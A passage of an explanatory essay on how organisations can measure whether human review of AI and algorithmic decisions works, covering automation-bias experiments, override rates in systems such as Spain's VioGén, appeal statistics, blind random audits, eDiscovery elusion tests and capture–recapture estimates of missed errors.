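Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. The researchers expected this to help, but in the last block these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial classifications were more accurate than their final ones in each of the last three blocks, so they changed correct classifications to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They also became less confident in their initial classifications, although these had not become significantly less accurate.

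So judging first did not protect the final decision, but an office could still benefit from recording those first judgements. They are a form of blind review, and comparing them with the AI's answers would show how often reviewers agree with the AI before it has influenced them.

An override log would also have given a better warning than the physicians' own reports. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so every correct classification was an override, and the override rate was 58%. In the first block, where the physicians were 81% accurate, the rate was at most 29%, and it would have been that high only if they had caught every AI mistake and rejected about a fifth of the correct answers. The log would have shown the rate across the whole group at least doubling, while most of the physicians reported no change. The failure was unusually severe, though, and in the last block the researchers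 also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which may have prompted some of the overrides.

The physicians' review reduced accuracy when the AI was working well and improved it when the AI failed. In the first block, the physicians were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 90% of the time. In the last, they got 58% right when the AI alone would have got nothing right. If a hospital's AI were always in one of these two states, review would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were in the failed state more than about 13% of the time. A monitoring team that spotted failures quickly would shorten these periods of failure and weaken the case for checking every recording.

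Physicians may not learn to distrust a faulty AI even when they see how patients respond to treatment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not. Physicians treated the patients and saw their responses, but struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

### Time pressure

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on an AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Each time, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%,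 the minimum for a type of DNA test.

The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved across the 25% threshold to the AI's side, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Of those 38, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%. They divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance that a wrong suggestion would overturn a correct judgement must have been higher than 7%.

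The countdown did affect how far people moved towards the AI. The researchers measured this as:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. Harmful changes also ended up further from the truth under time pressure, at 28 percentage points on average instead of 19. An override log would miss this kind of influence because it would record the 30% as an objection to the AI's 40%, even though the expert had moved halfway towards the AI's answer.

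*Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer analysis of the same experiment, found that experts who were more experienced, or had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. The evidence on time pressure is limited. There were only 19 harmful changes in each condition, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. A countdown on a single image also differs from the pressure of a long queue, as Rosbach and colleagues point out. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether staff with 1,250 claims would copy the AI more often than staff with 1,000.

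### Reviewers who agree too little

Reviewers can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

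The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but made their assessments worse when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' assessments by 4%.

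To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Their model has this form:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = a × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + b × log(odds before)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. The ideal reader has a = 1 and b = 1, while the model that best fitted the radiologists had a = 0.26 and b = 0.88. Suppose a reader puts the probability of disease at 50%, then sees AI evidence with a strength of 16. The ideal reader would raise the probability to 94%, but a radiologist who gave the AI a weight of 0.26 would raise it only to 67%.

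The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who has already counted a faint shadow as evidence may count it again when the AI responds to the same shadow. This helps explain how people can give an AI too little weight on average and still be misled by it.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of missing a disease and a radiologist's fee of $10. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist assisted by the AI. When the AI was confident that disease was absent, its predictions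 made radiologists more accurate, but not as accurate as the AI alone. The predictions did not save time either.

This is a real argument for cutting some human review. It does not depend on reviewers agreeing with the AI, because the researchers compared both the AI and the radiologists with a separate standard. They also used the AI's predictions to choose which cases to leave to it, whereas the claims manager would pick nine in ten at random. The radiologists' disagreements with the AI would have been a poor guide to its reliability, because most of the radiologists would have matched the specialists more closely by following it.

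The calculation is limited because it uses old patient records and an AI from 2019, and considers one disease at a time. It also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. They might work differently if they received only the cases that the AI could not settle, and training might help them use its predictions better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), a later experiment with fact-checkers, again found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions. The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a reviewer can undervalue an AI and still check its work less carefully.

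### How much to discount agreement

The size of the inflation differs widely between these experiments. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised agreement by 41 to 47 percentage points among the crowdworkers who labelled conversations. Among the pathology experts, it raised agreement about the 25% threshold by at most 12 points, and some of that may be chance, because people who estimate the same image twice don't always give the same answer. GPT-4's score was not measurably inflated for the label on which the control group already largely agreed with it. Most of the radiologists would have done better if they had agreed with their AI more.

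Agreement seems to be inflated most when several answers are plausible and reviewers have no firm view. But the crowdworkers and the pathologists differed in both expertise and task, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Comparing tutors and crowdworkers on the same task suggests that expertise explains only part of the difference.

An office therefore can't take a standard figure from these experiments and subtract it from its own agreement rate. Suppose the claims staff agree with 99% of the AI's proposals. If seeing the AI's answers raised agreement by 12 points, they would have agreed with 87% independently; if it raised agreement by 45 points, they would have agreed with 54%. The office can find out which is closer only by having staff judge claims without seeing the AI's answers. Even then, low agreement would not prove that the AI was wrong, as the radiologists show.

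The detection rates are also hard to apply to everyday review. Four of the seven scored emissions figures were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions and every mark that the teachers saw. The AI in the invented claims example is wrong in only one case out of 20. If people look less carefully when mistakes are rare, everyday reviewers will catch a smaller share of them than these participants did. But a clerk who knows the policies and answers for the decision may take more care than a volunteer in an online study.

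## Override counts from systems in use

Records from working systems show how staff treat an algorithm's outputs on real cases. But override counts usually come without an independent check of which outputs were wrong, so people with opposite views of a system can cite the same count.

### Spain's 95% figure

Spain's Interior Ministry has used a system called VioGén since 2007 to predict whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. A police officer uses the woman's account, witnesses and police records to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. A formula adds up the weighted answers to give a risk level. Until 2025 there were five levels, usually translated as negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. The level determines the protection the woman gets, from occasional phone calls at "low" to a permanent guard at "extreme".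 Once the level appears, the system prompts the officer to say whether they agree with it.

Officers agree with VioGén about 95% of the time, according to figures Spanish officials gave the New York Times for an investigation that The Star republished in 2024. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the audit group Eticas, gives the same figure, as does the ministry's own handbook, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018). Both take it from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona. The thesis was an insider's work. An article by Zurita Bayona (2013), in *La lucha contra la violencia de género*, lists the author's workplace as the coordination office of the ministry's security secretariat, the department responsible for VioGén.

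The ministry has since replaced the form at least twice, in 2016 and 2019, so the thesis describes how officers responded to a different set of questions. The officials' figure may come from a newer count, but the newspaper does not say so. Eticas also changes 95% of cases to "95% of police officers", which is a different claim. The figure for cases could be the same whether every officer changes one score in 20, and so uses their judgement at least occasionally, or one officer in 20 makes all the changes and the rest perhaps never question a score.

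Sources differ on whether officers could lower a score as well as raise it. Eticas reports that they could only raise it. The 2018 handbook mentions no such limit and says that an officer who disagrees can assign whatever level seems most appropriate. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman's risk as low and officers recorded it as negligible without further enquiries. In September 2020 a Spanish court held the ministry liable for the poor protection she received. So either the limit came later or those officers found a way round it, and some of the overrides in the 2014 figure may have left women with less protection.

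The Star describes what appears to be the same case, in which a man killed his wife near Seville in 2016, but it attributes the negligible rating to VioGén. If it is the same case, that attribution is wrong, because the officers overrode the algorithm and lowered an already low score to negligible.

When officers can only override a score upward, an officer who thinks a "medium" should be a "low" has to leave it alone, and the case is logged as agreement. Officers can also change the result without overriding it. Under the current rules, they can fill in the initial form as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, and only the last version counts. An officer who learns from a neighbour that the man owns a gun can correct the answer and get a new score. This human check is useful, but it would not appear in the override rate.

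### What happened to the women

According to ministry figures in The Star, about 8% of women whom VioGén rated as at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated as low risk later reported further harm. These are not error rates, because women rated as low risk still face some risk, and 14 in 100 suffering further harm may be roughly what should be expected at that level. The rates are hard to compare with those at higher levels, where police action in response to the score may have prevented harm. The figures also leave out women who were harmed again and did not report it.

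About 83% of Spain's 92,000 active cases, or roughly 76,000, were at the levels that indicate little risk. If 8% to 14% of these led to further harm, that would be 6,000 to 11,000 cases. Officers who changed 5% of all 92,000 scores would have made 4,600 changes. Even if every change had raised a low score, officers would have moved up fewer women than the number who stayed at the low levels and suffered further harm.

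The most widely quoted evidence against VioGén comes from judicial reports that The New York Times examined. The reports, published almost every year from 2010 to 2022, gave the risk scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 (56%) as at negligible or low risk.

Of the women killed in the 98 cases, 56% had low VioGén scores. VioGén's error rate can't be calculated from this sample, because that would require knowing how many of all the women with low scores should have had higher ones, and the sample contains no women who survived. The ministry says that about 0.03% of the women assessed since 2007 were later killed. If 56% of the women killed had low scores, and 83% of all women assessed did, then about 0.02% of women with low scores were killed, or one in 5,000.

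The 56% suggests that the scores contain some information. If VioGén had assigned its levels at random in the same proportions, about 83% of the women killed would have been at the two lowest levels, the same share as among all women. That share may have been higher during the years of the killings, since, according to Eticas, 94% of active cases were at those levels in 2015 and 87% in 2021. Killings therefore seem to have been rarer among women with low scores than among women with higher scores, even though the latter received extra protection. The comparison is rough because the 98 cases were not a random sample and the ministry would not release the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment.

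The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. These are reasons not to treat every low score in the sample as a mistake, but they don't account for all 55 cases. Each case still deserves an investigation into what the form or the officer missed.

The sample is even weaker evidence about the officers, because a review of killings leaves out the overrides that worked. If an officer raised a woman's score and the extra protection saved her life, she would not be among the 98.

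*AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) adds to the confusion by misquoting the figure as 55 of 247, which would make the share 22% instead of 56%. The number 55 also appears in *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (eldiario.es, 2022), but there it is the number of women in Eticas's sample of 126 killings who had received protection that proved insufficient.

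### Two readings of the same agreement

Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and "are delegating their agency onto the system". Eticas argues that the law should require independent audits of VioGén, as Spanish law already does for fully automated decisions by public bodies. The ministry's handbook mentions the same figure while stressing that officers are free to correct the result and that the assessment does not rest on a "mere machine".

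The figure is not enough to tell which of them is right. Officers investigate the case and fill in the form themselves, so they might agree with the result because it reflects what they found. They might also accept it because they don't have time to think of anything better. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload, but says it has no data on how workload affects women's protection.

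The ministry refused access to its data, so Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the system. More than 80% reported problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock soon after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. The ministry told eldiario.es that the study lacked academic rigour because it used only 31 interviews, compared with over five million risk assessments.

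The ministry is right that the interviews can't show how common these problems are. Eticas found the women through a network of survivors and chose them from four regions, so they may differ from other women who report violence. But the five million assessments are a poor comparison. A sample's precision depends mainly on its own size and how researchers choose it, so a random sample of a few thousand would be informative about five million cases. The assessments also don't show whether a frightened woman left something out. If she did, the officer and the formula would work from the same incomplete answers and could easily agree on a score that was too low.

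The ministry has better evidence for VioGén than the officers' agreement with it. Researchers followed 7,147 new reports from October and November 2016 and compared the scores with later violence. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2017 study by the system's developers that put its "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who suffers further violence has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. The result supports VioGén's ability to rank women by risk, although Eticas points out that people involved in developing the system carried out most of the studies. It does not show whether officers improve on the ranking, which would require comparing outcomes with both the original score and the officer's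 final one.

The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced VioGén-2 from 30 June 2025 and removed the negligible risk level. It acknowledges that some women at that level had later suffered attacks, some of them serious. Officers can still only raise a score, and the system does not learn from new cases or adjust its own thresholds. Sanz Gallardo (2026) still relies on the 95% figure to argue that police follow the algorithm with little scrutiny, and gives no separate figure for VioGén-2.

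A new count would be hard to compare with the old one. An officer who would once have raised a woman's risk rating from negligible to low now finds it already at low and has nothing to change. The override rate could therefore fall even if every officer made the same judgements as before.

### Clerks who could not object in Poland

The reasons for agreement are clearer in the Polish employment offices, where an algorithm assigned each person one of three profiles, which determined what help the office could offer. Some managers discouraged or forbade changes to these profiles. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. It said this was because they had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the algorithm was objective. Combining records from offices that forbade changes with those from other offices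 would also lower the national override rate and make the algorithm look better.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office warned in 2018 that the profiling could lead to discrimination. The same year, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, had to define the data the government collected for profiling. The government abolished the system in 2019. Clerks could not have fixed the legal fault by changing profiles, so override counts would not have revealed it even if clerks had used the override button carefully.

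### A fault that tested the staff

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made it possible to see whether staff resisted wrong scores. The county's child-welfare office uses a tool that scores reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Call screeners see the score and decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners saw incorrect scores.

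De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied these decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They recalculated the scores with the correct inputs to compare calls that had similar displayed scores but different correct scores. If the screeners had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have treated these calls alike.

The screeners' decisions moved towards the tool's recommendations after the county introduced it. But the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

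This is much stronger evidence about reviewers than Spain's 95%, because the researchers could identify wrong scores without relying on the screeners' decisions. But it does not show the county how often the tool was wrong about children, because the reference standard was the score the tool should have shown, and that score could also be wrong about a family.

The result may also overstate how well the screeners catch other kinds of error. They had heard the allegation and could consult other information about the family, which may have made a distorted score look odd. They might have found mistakes harder to notice if the tool had calculated everything correctly but given too little weight to a certain danger. Similarly, people in the emissions experiment caught most digit errors but few errors of definition.

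Screeners who resist wrong scores can also have a high override rate. Suppose 5% of a tool's scores are wrong, and an office's screeners override 40% of the wrong scores and 20% of the correct ones. They would override 21% of all scores, and most of those overrides would be mistakes. The office could truthfully report that its staff were twice as likely to override a wrong score as a correct one, yet it might get better results from the tool alone.

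### Reversals on appeal

Organisations may also cite how few of their decisions are reversed on appeal. An appeal can be more careful than the original review, but it covers only the cases that people bring. In the claims office, a customer might contest a wrongful refusal, but nobody is likely to appeal an overpayment.

Even among refusals, the result depends on who appeals. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims a month, 200 of them wrongly, and the appeal panel always reaches the right answer. The table shows the results when 5% of correctly refused claimants appeal and the share of wrongly refused claimants who appeal varies.

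| Wrongly refused people who appeal | Total appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Successful appeals as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 6% |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 2% | 44 | 4 | 9% | 0.4% |

The true error rate among refusals is 20% in every row. The appeal success rate matches it only when wrongly and correctly refused people are equally likely to appeal, and the office can't check this without knowing which refusals were wrong. Dividing successful appeals by all refusals understates the error rate in every row, because it counts wrong refusals as correct when the person didn't appeal.

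Some people may not appeal because they don't know there is anything to contest. In Eticas's interviews, 35% of the women said nobody had told them their risk score. Others may need help to challenge a decision. One woman told the New York Times that police repeatedly rated her as low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything, and that her score rose to extreme only after she worked with a specialist lawyer. If the people least able to complain are also the ones the system has the worst information about, appeals will miss many of the errors that matter most.

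An appeal may not be independent of the AI either. In the Seville case, the judge cited VioGén's risk rating when refusing a restraining order. AlgorithmWatch describes another case in which a judge relied partly on a low rating when refusing to stop a father from seeing his two daughters. The father killed them seven months later. If a judge upholds a decision because of the score, the additional agreement on record is not an independent opinion.

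### Colorado's presumption of influence

Under rules that Colorado adopted in November 2026, a score that a reviewer saw is presumed to have influenced the decision unless the organisation produces evidence that it did not. The claims manager's 99% agreement rate would be poor evidence of independence, because staff who copied the AI would also agree with it that often. Frequent overrides would not prove independence either. The Greek teachers often changed the proposed mark, but their final marks still tended to be too close to it.

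A judgement that the reviewer recorded before seeing the score and did not change afterwards would be more convincing. An organisation could also withhold the score from reviewers in a random share of cases and compare those decisions with the rest. If the decisions differed between the two groups, that would support the presumption instead.

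## Blind audits of a random sample

Withholding the AI's answer can also show how often the AI is wrong, which the override counts from Spain and Poland could not. In a blind audit, someone judges a random sample of the AI's cases without seeing the AI's answers or the first reviewer's decisions. The office then compares the auditor's answers with the AI's and reports the AI's error rate with an interval that accounts for sampling error.

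The sample has to come from all of the AI's outputs. In the invented claims office, that includes the proposals that staff approved and, if the manager's plan goes ahead, the nine claims in ten that nobody checks. A computer should choose the claims, and auditors should not be able to swap a difficult file for an easy one, since the AI may well make more of its mistakes on difficult files.

Suppose the office audits 1,000 claims and the AI is wrong on 50 of them, or 5%. Auditors who see the AI's proposals and notice only a fifth of the mistakes will report 10, or 1%. Blind auditors who judge every claim accurately will report all 50. If auditors find errors in a share p of n cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for the error rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

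| Auditors | Claims audited | Errors reported | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and accurate | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| See the AI's answer | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| See the AI's answer | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The interval doesn't account for mistakes the auditors missed, so auditing ten times as many claims in the same way only narrows it around the wrong figure. That figure would also match the staff's 1% override rate, and the manager might take the match as proof that the staff had caught everything.

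Blind auditors make mistakes too. If they get 3% of claims wrong, independently of the AI, they will disagree with it on 7.7% of claims even though the AI is wrong on only 5%. The office should therefore re-examine each disagreement before counting it as an AI error. A third person can settle it, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI.

If the office recorded what staff did with the audited claims, it can use the same sample to estimate the detection rate. If staff had overridden 8 of the 50 wrong proposals, the estimate would be 16%, with an interval from about 7% to 29%. The interval is wide because it is based on only 50 claims, and planted errors can narrow it much faster.

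A blind audit is slow because the auditor has to work through the file from the beginning. At half an hour a claim, auditing 1,000 claims would take 500 hours, compared with the 833 hours a month that staff spend on review. The office could probably spare that much time once or twice a year, so it matters how small a sample would be enough.

### How many cases to audit

The manager would presumably like the audit to find no errors at all, but even that wouldn't prove that the AI makes none. If the error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

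(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but small samples, this is very close to 3/n.

| Cases audited, with no errors | Approximate upper bound (3/n) | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If 250 audits find no errors, that is good evidence that the AI is wrong no more than 1.2% of the time. Utah uses 250 cases as a threshold in one prescription scheme. In an office with 10,000 claims a month, a 1.2% error rate would still mean 120 wrong decisions. The upper bound rises to about 1.9% with one error in 250 audits and 2.5% with two. It hardly depends on the total number of claims, so 250 audits are about as informative for an office with a million claims as for one with 10,000.

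If an AI must have an error-free sample to pass, a good AI will often fail. With a true error rate of 0.5%, well under the 1.2% bound, a sample of 250 will have no errors only 29% of the time. The manager might then be tempted to keep drawing samples until one has no errors. An AI that is wrong 1.2% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each test, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 tests. The office should set the sample size and pass mark before it starts, and count every sample it draws.

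### Rare and serious errors

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would do severe harm, for example by refusing to pay for urgent treatment. A random sample of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing no such proposal. To show that these errors happen less than once in 10,000 claims, the office would need to audit about 30,000 claims, or three months' output, without finding a single such error.

Stratified sampling is a partial solution. The office divides the outputs into groups and samples more heavily from those where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 10,000 claims are for serious injuries, and the AI is wrong on 14% of these and 4% of the rest. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 injury claims. If the office instead audits 500 claims from each group, it should find about 70 errors among the injury claims and 20 among the others.

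To estimate its overall error rate, the office has to weight each group by its real size. The injury claims contain an estimated 1,000 × 14% = 140 errors and the others 9,000 × 4% = 360, which makes 500 errors in 10,000 claims, or 5%. Pooling the audits would instead give 90 errors in 1,000, or 9%, because injury claims are overrepresented in the sample. The interval for the whole office is slightly wider than with a simple random sample, at ±1.6 percentage points instead of ±1.4. But the interval for injury claims shrinks from about ±7 points to ±3, which is worthwhile if those are the claims the office worries about.

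This works only as well as the office can predict where the serious mistakes will be. A wrongful refusal that leaves someone homeless may be among the small household claims, so the office should keep sampling those too.

### Rescreening cervical smears

US law already requires something like this for cervical smears. A technician checks each slide for abnormal cells, and a supervisor must confirm every abnormal reading. Laboratories must also recheck at least 10% of the smears that technicians read as negative before they report the results, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. They must choose these cases at random and include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced technician does the second reading. Checking both kinds of result avoids the partial verification bias that arises when a supervisor rechecks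 reviewers' overrides of the AI but not their approvals.

The rescreening corrects few mistakes. If a laboratory reads 20,000 smears as negative in a year and 100 of them are abnormal, a random 10% would include about 10 of the 100, so even perfect second readers would leave about 90 women with a wrong result. The rescreening is more useful as a measurement. Each year the laboratory has to count the negative smears that a second reading reclassified and compare each technician's results with those of the whole laboratory.

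Supervisors also use the second readings to set a limit on each technician's workload, and they must reassess that limit at least every six months. No technician may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories may not treat that maximum as a target. A technician who misses abnormal smears because of a heavy workload should therefore be given fewer slides, whereas the claims office manager gave each reviewer more work because the override rate was low.

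But the rule doesn't require second readers to be blind to the first result. Readers who know that every slide in the pile came back negative may not expect to find anything. If they noticed only half of the abnormal smears, the imaginary laboratory would find 5, multiply by 10 and estimate that it had missed 50 in the year, when the true figure was 100. Mixing in some slides that the first reader had called abnormal would make the first result harder to guess.

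When a patient has cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine all the normal or negative smears it still holds for her from the previous five years. This review can find serious misses that a random sample would almost never include. It can't give an error rate, because it starts from women who became ill, much as the study of VioGén's scores started from women who had been killed. A reviewer who knows the diagnosis may also see signs on an old slide that nobody could fairly have been expected to spot.

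### Documents that software discards

Lawyers face a similar problem in US lawsuits, where each side must hand over documents that are relevant to the other side's requests. The collections can contain millions of files, so software often discards most of them before anyone reads them. In an "elusion test", lawyers draw a random sample of the discarded documents and count how many are relevant.

In a 2023 patent case, a company searched for relevant documents with keywords instead of AI. Favro, the court-appointed special master, describes the results in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. The company found 2 relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 discarded ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That rate suggests that about 530 of all 662,502 discarded documents were relevant, but because the sample contained only two, the 95% interval runs from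 roughly 70 to 2,000.

Although a rate of 0.08% is low, those 530 documents are nearly ten times the 54 that the company had just produced. Similarly, if one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, a fraud-detection AI that passes every claim as honest has an error rate of only 0.1% but finds no fraud.

The other side in the patent case then proposed a new search term, which found 28 more documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro saw this as a reason to question the test's reliability, and ordered the company to review the results of another search. The order seems sensible, but the 28 documents are weak evidence of a problem with the sample. A random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times out of ten, because it is too small to reliably include such rare documents.

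Elusion tests have a more basic weakness when people and software share the work. In a common arrangement, software sends the most promising documents to human reviewers, learns from their decisions and stops when few relevant documents seem to be left. A relevant document can be missed because the software never shows it to a reviewer or because a reviewer marks it as irrelevant. An elusion test that samples only the unread documents will miss every relevant document that a reviewer marked as irrelevant.

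ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by Douglas Forrest, has a hypothetical example with five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

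The most important figure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. A lawyer who samples only the last group has to assume that the reviewers were always right, and so calculates recall as 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. A human reviewer had looked at most of the relevant documents that the review missed.

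Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and the reviewers in this example are unusually bad, but real reviews show similar gaps. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In *Results Are In*, Keeling describes a test at the law firm Redgrave on about 45,000 documents from a real archive. One lawyer used a generative AI tool, while a team of 24 people used older software that learns from reviewers' verdicts. The team's elusion test found no relevant documents among the discards, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how either review had classified them. Measured against the expert's judgments, the team's recall was 64%.

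The expert had marked only 73 documents as relevant, so the interval around the 64% is wide, from about 53% to 74%, but even the upper end is well below 100%.

The same blind sample produced good evidence for using less human review. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI found 88% of the relevant documents and required 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team spent 1,123 hours. The AI also flagged more irrelevant documents, which somebody might have to weed out later. These findings did not depend on how often the lawyer agreed with the AI. But Cameron notes that they cover only yes-or-no decisions. If an AI writes a summary or a chronology, a blind auditor has no single right answer to compare it with.

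Courts have begun to require this broader kind of sample. In a price-fixing case against chicken producers, *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) required a sample of 500 documents that the review had marked relevant, 500 that reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that software had discarded. The producing side had to mix them and give them to a knowledgeable lawyer without indicating which group each came from. If people had done the whole review without such software, 2,500 documents that they had rejected replaced the last two groups, so the same blind test applied to human review.

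Gilbert's order treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but does not make it a pass mark. The two sides also had to look at what the review had missed, because a few important documents can matter more than many near-duplicates. If a substantial number of important documents were still missing, the review had to continue and the test might have to be repeated. An office auditing its AI could likewise read the AI's wrong proposals as well as count them.

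In April 2025, a New Jersey judge settled a dispute over the same issue in a case about insulin prices. The defendant had proposed to rely on an elusion sample, and the judge ordered it to follow the method from the chicken case (eDiscovery Today, *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court*, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, three of whom work for the company behind the AI tool in the Redgrave test, also recommends a single sample across the whole collection when a review combines several methods.

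### Errors that two checkers both miss

Even careful blind auditors will miss some errors. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish in the lake.

Suppose two people separately check the same claims. One finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first checker found 12 of the second's 20, or 60%. If the first checker found the same share of all errors, then 30 is 60% of the total, which must be about 50:

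total errors ≈ 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together, the two checkers found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different errors, so they both missed about 12 of an estimated 50. This method doesn't require knowing the true number of errors in advance, but the estimate is rough. If the checkers had found 10 errors in common instead of 12, the estimated total would have been 60, and with 14 it would have been 43.

The method assumes that the errors one checker finds are no easier than average for the other to find, but in practice some errors are easier for everyone. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 digit errors and 100 definition errors, and two checkers work independently at the detection rates from the emissions experiment, 82% for digit errors and 31% for definition errors. Each finds 113 errors, about 77 of them in common. The formula then gives a total of 166 errors instead of the true 200, because the easy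 errors make up most of the overlap and make both checkers look more thorough than they are.

The estimate doesn't include errors that neither checker can recognise. If the claims contained another 50 mistakes about a rule that neither checker had heard of, the lists would still have 30, 20 and 12 entries, and the estimate would still be 50. To reduce shared blind spots, the office should choose checkers with different training and keep the AI's answers from both. Even then, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

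False alarms push the estimate up. If each checker also flagged 5 correct claims, with none in common, the estimate would be 35 × 25 / 12, or about 73. Somebody therefore needs to confirm the errors on both lists before the office calculates the estimate.

### When the auditors are unsure

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that a good enough auditor could recognise an error. That assumption broke down in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026). The researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to say whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI's help and once without, four weeks apart. Half of the X-rays showed arthritis, according to labels from a public collection. By the same labels, the AI was right on 70% of the images, because the researchers had chosen images on which it made a set number of mistakes.

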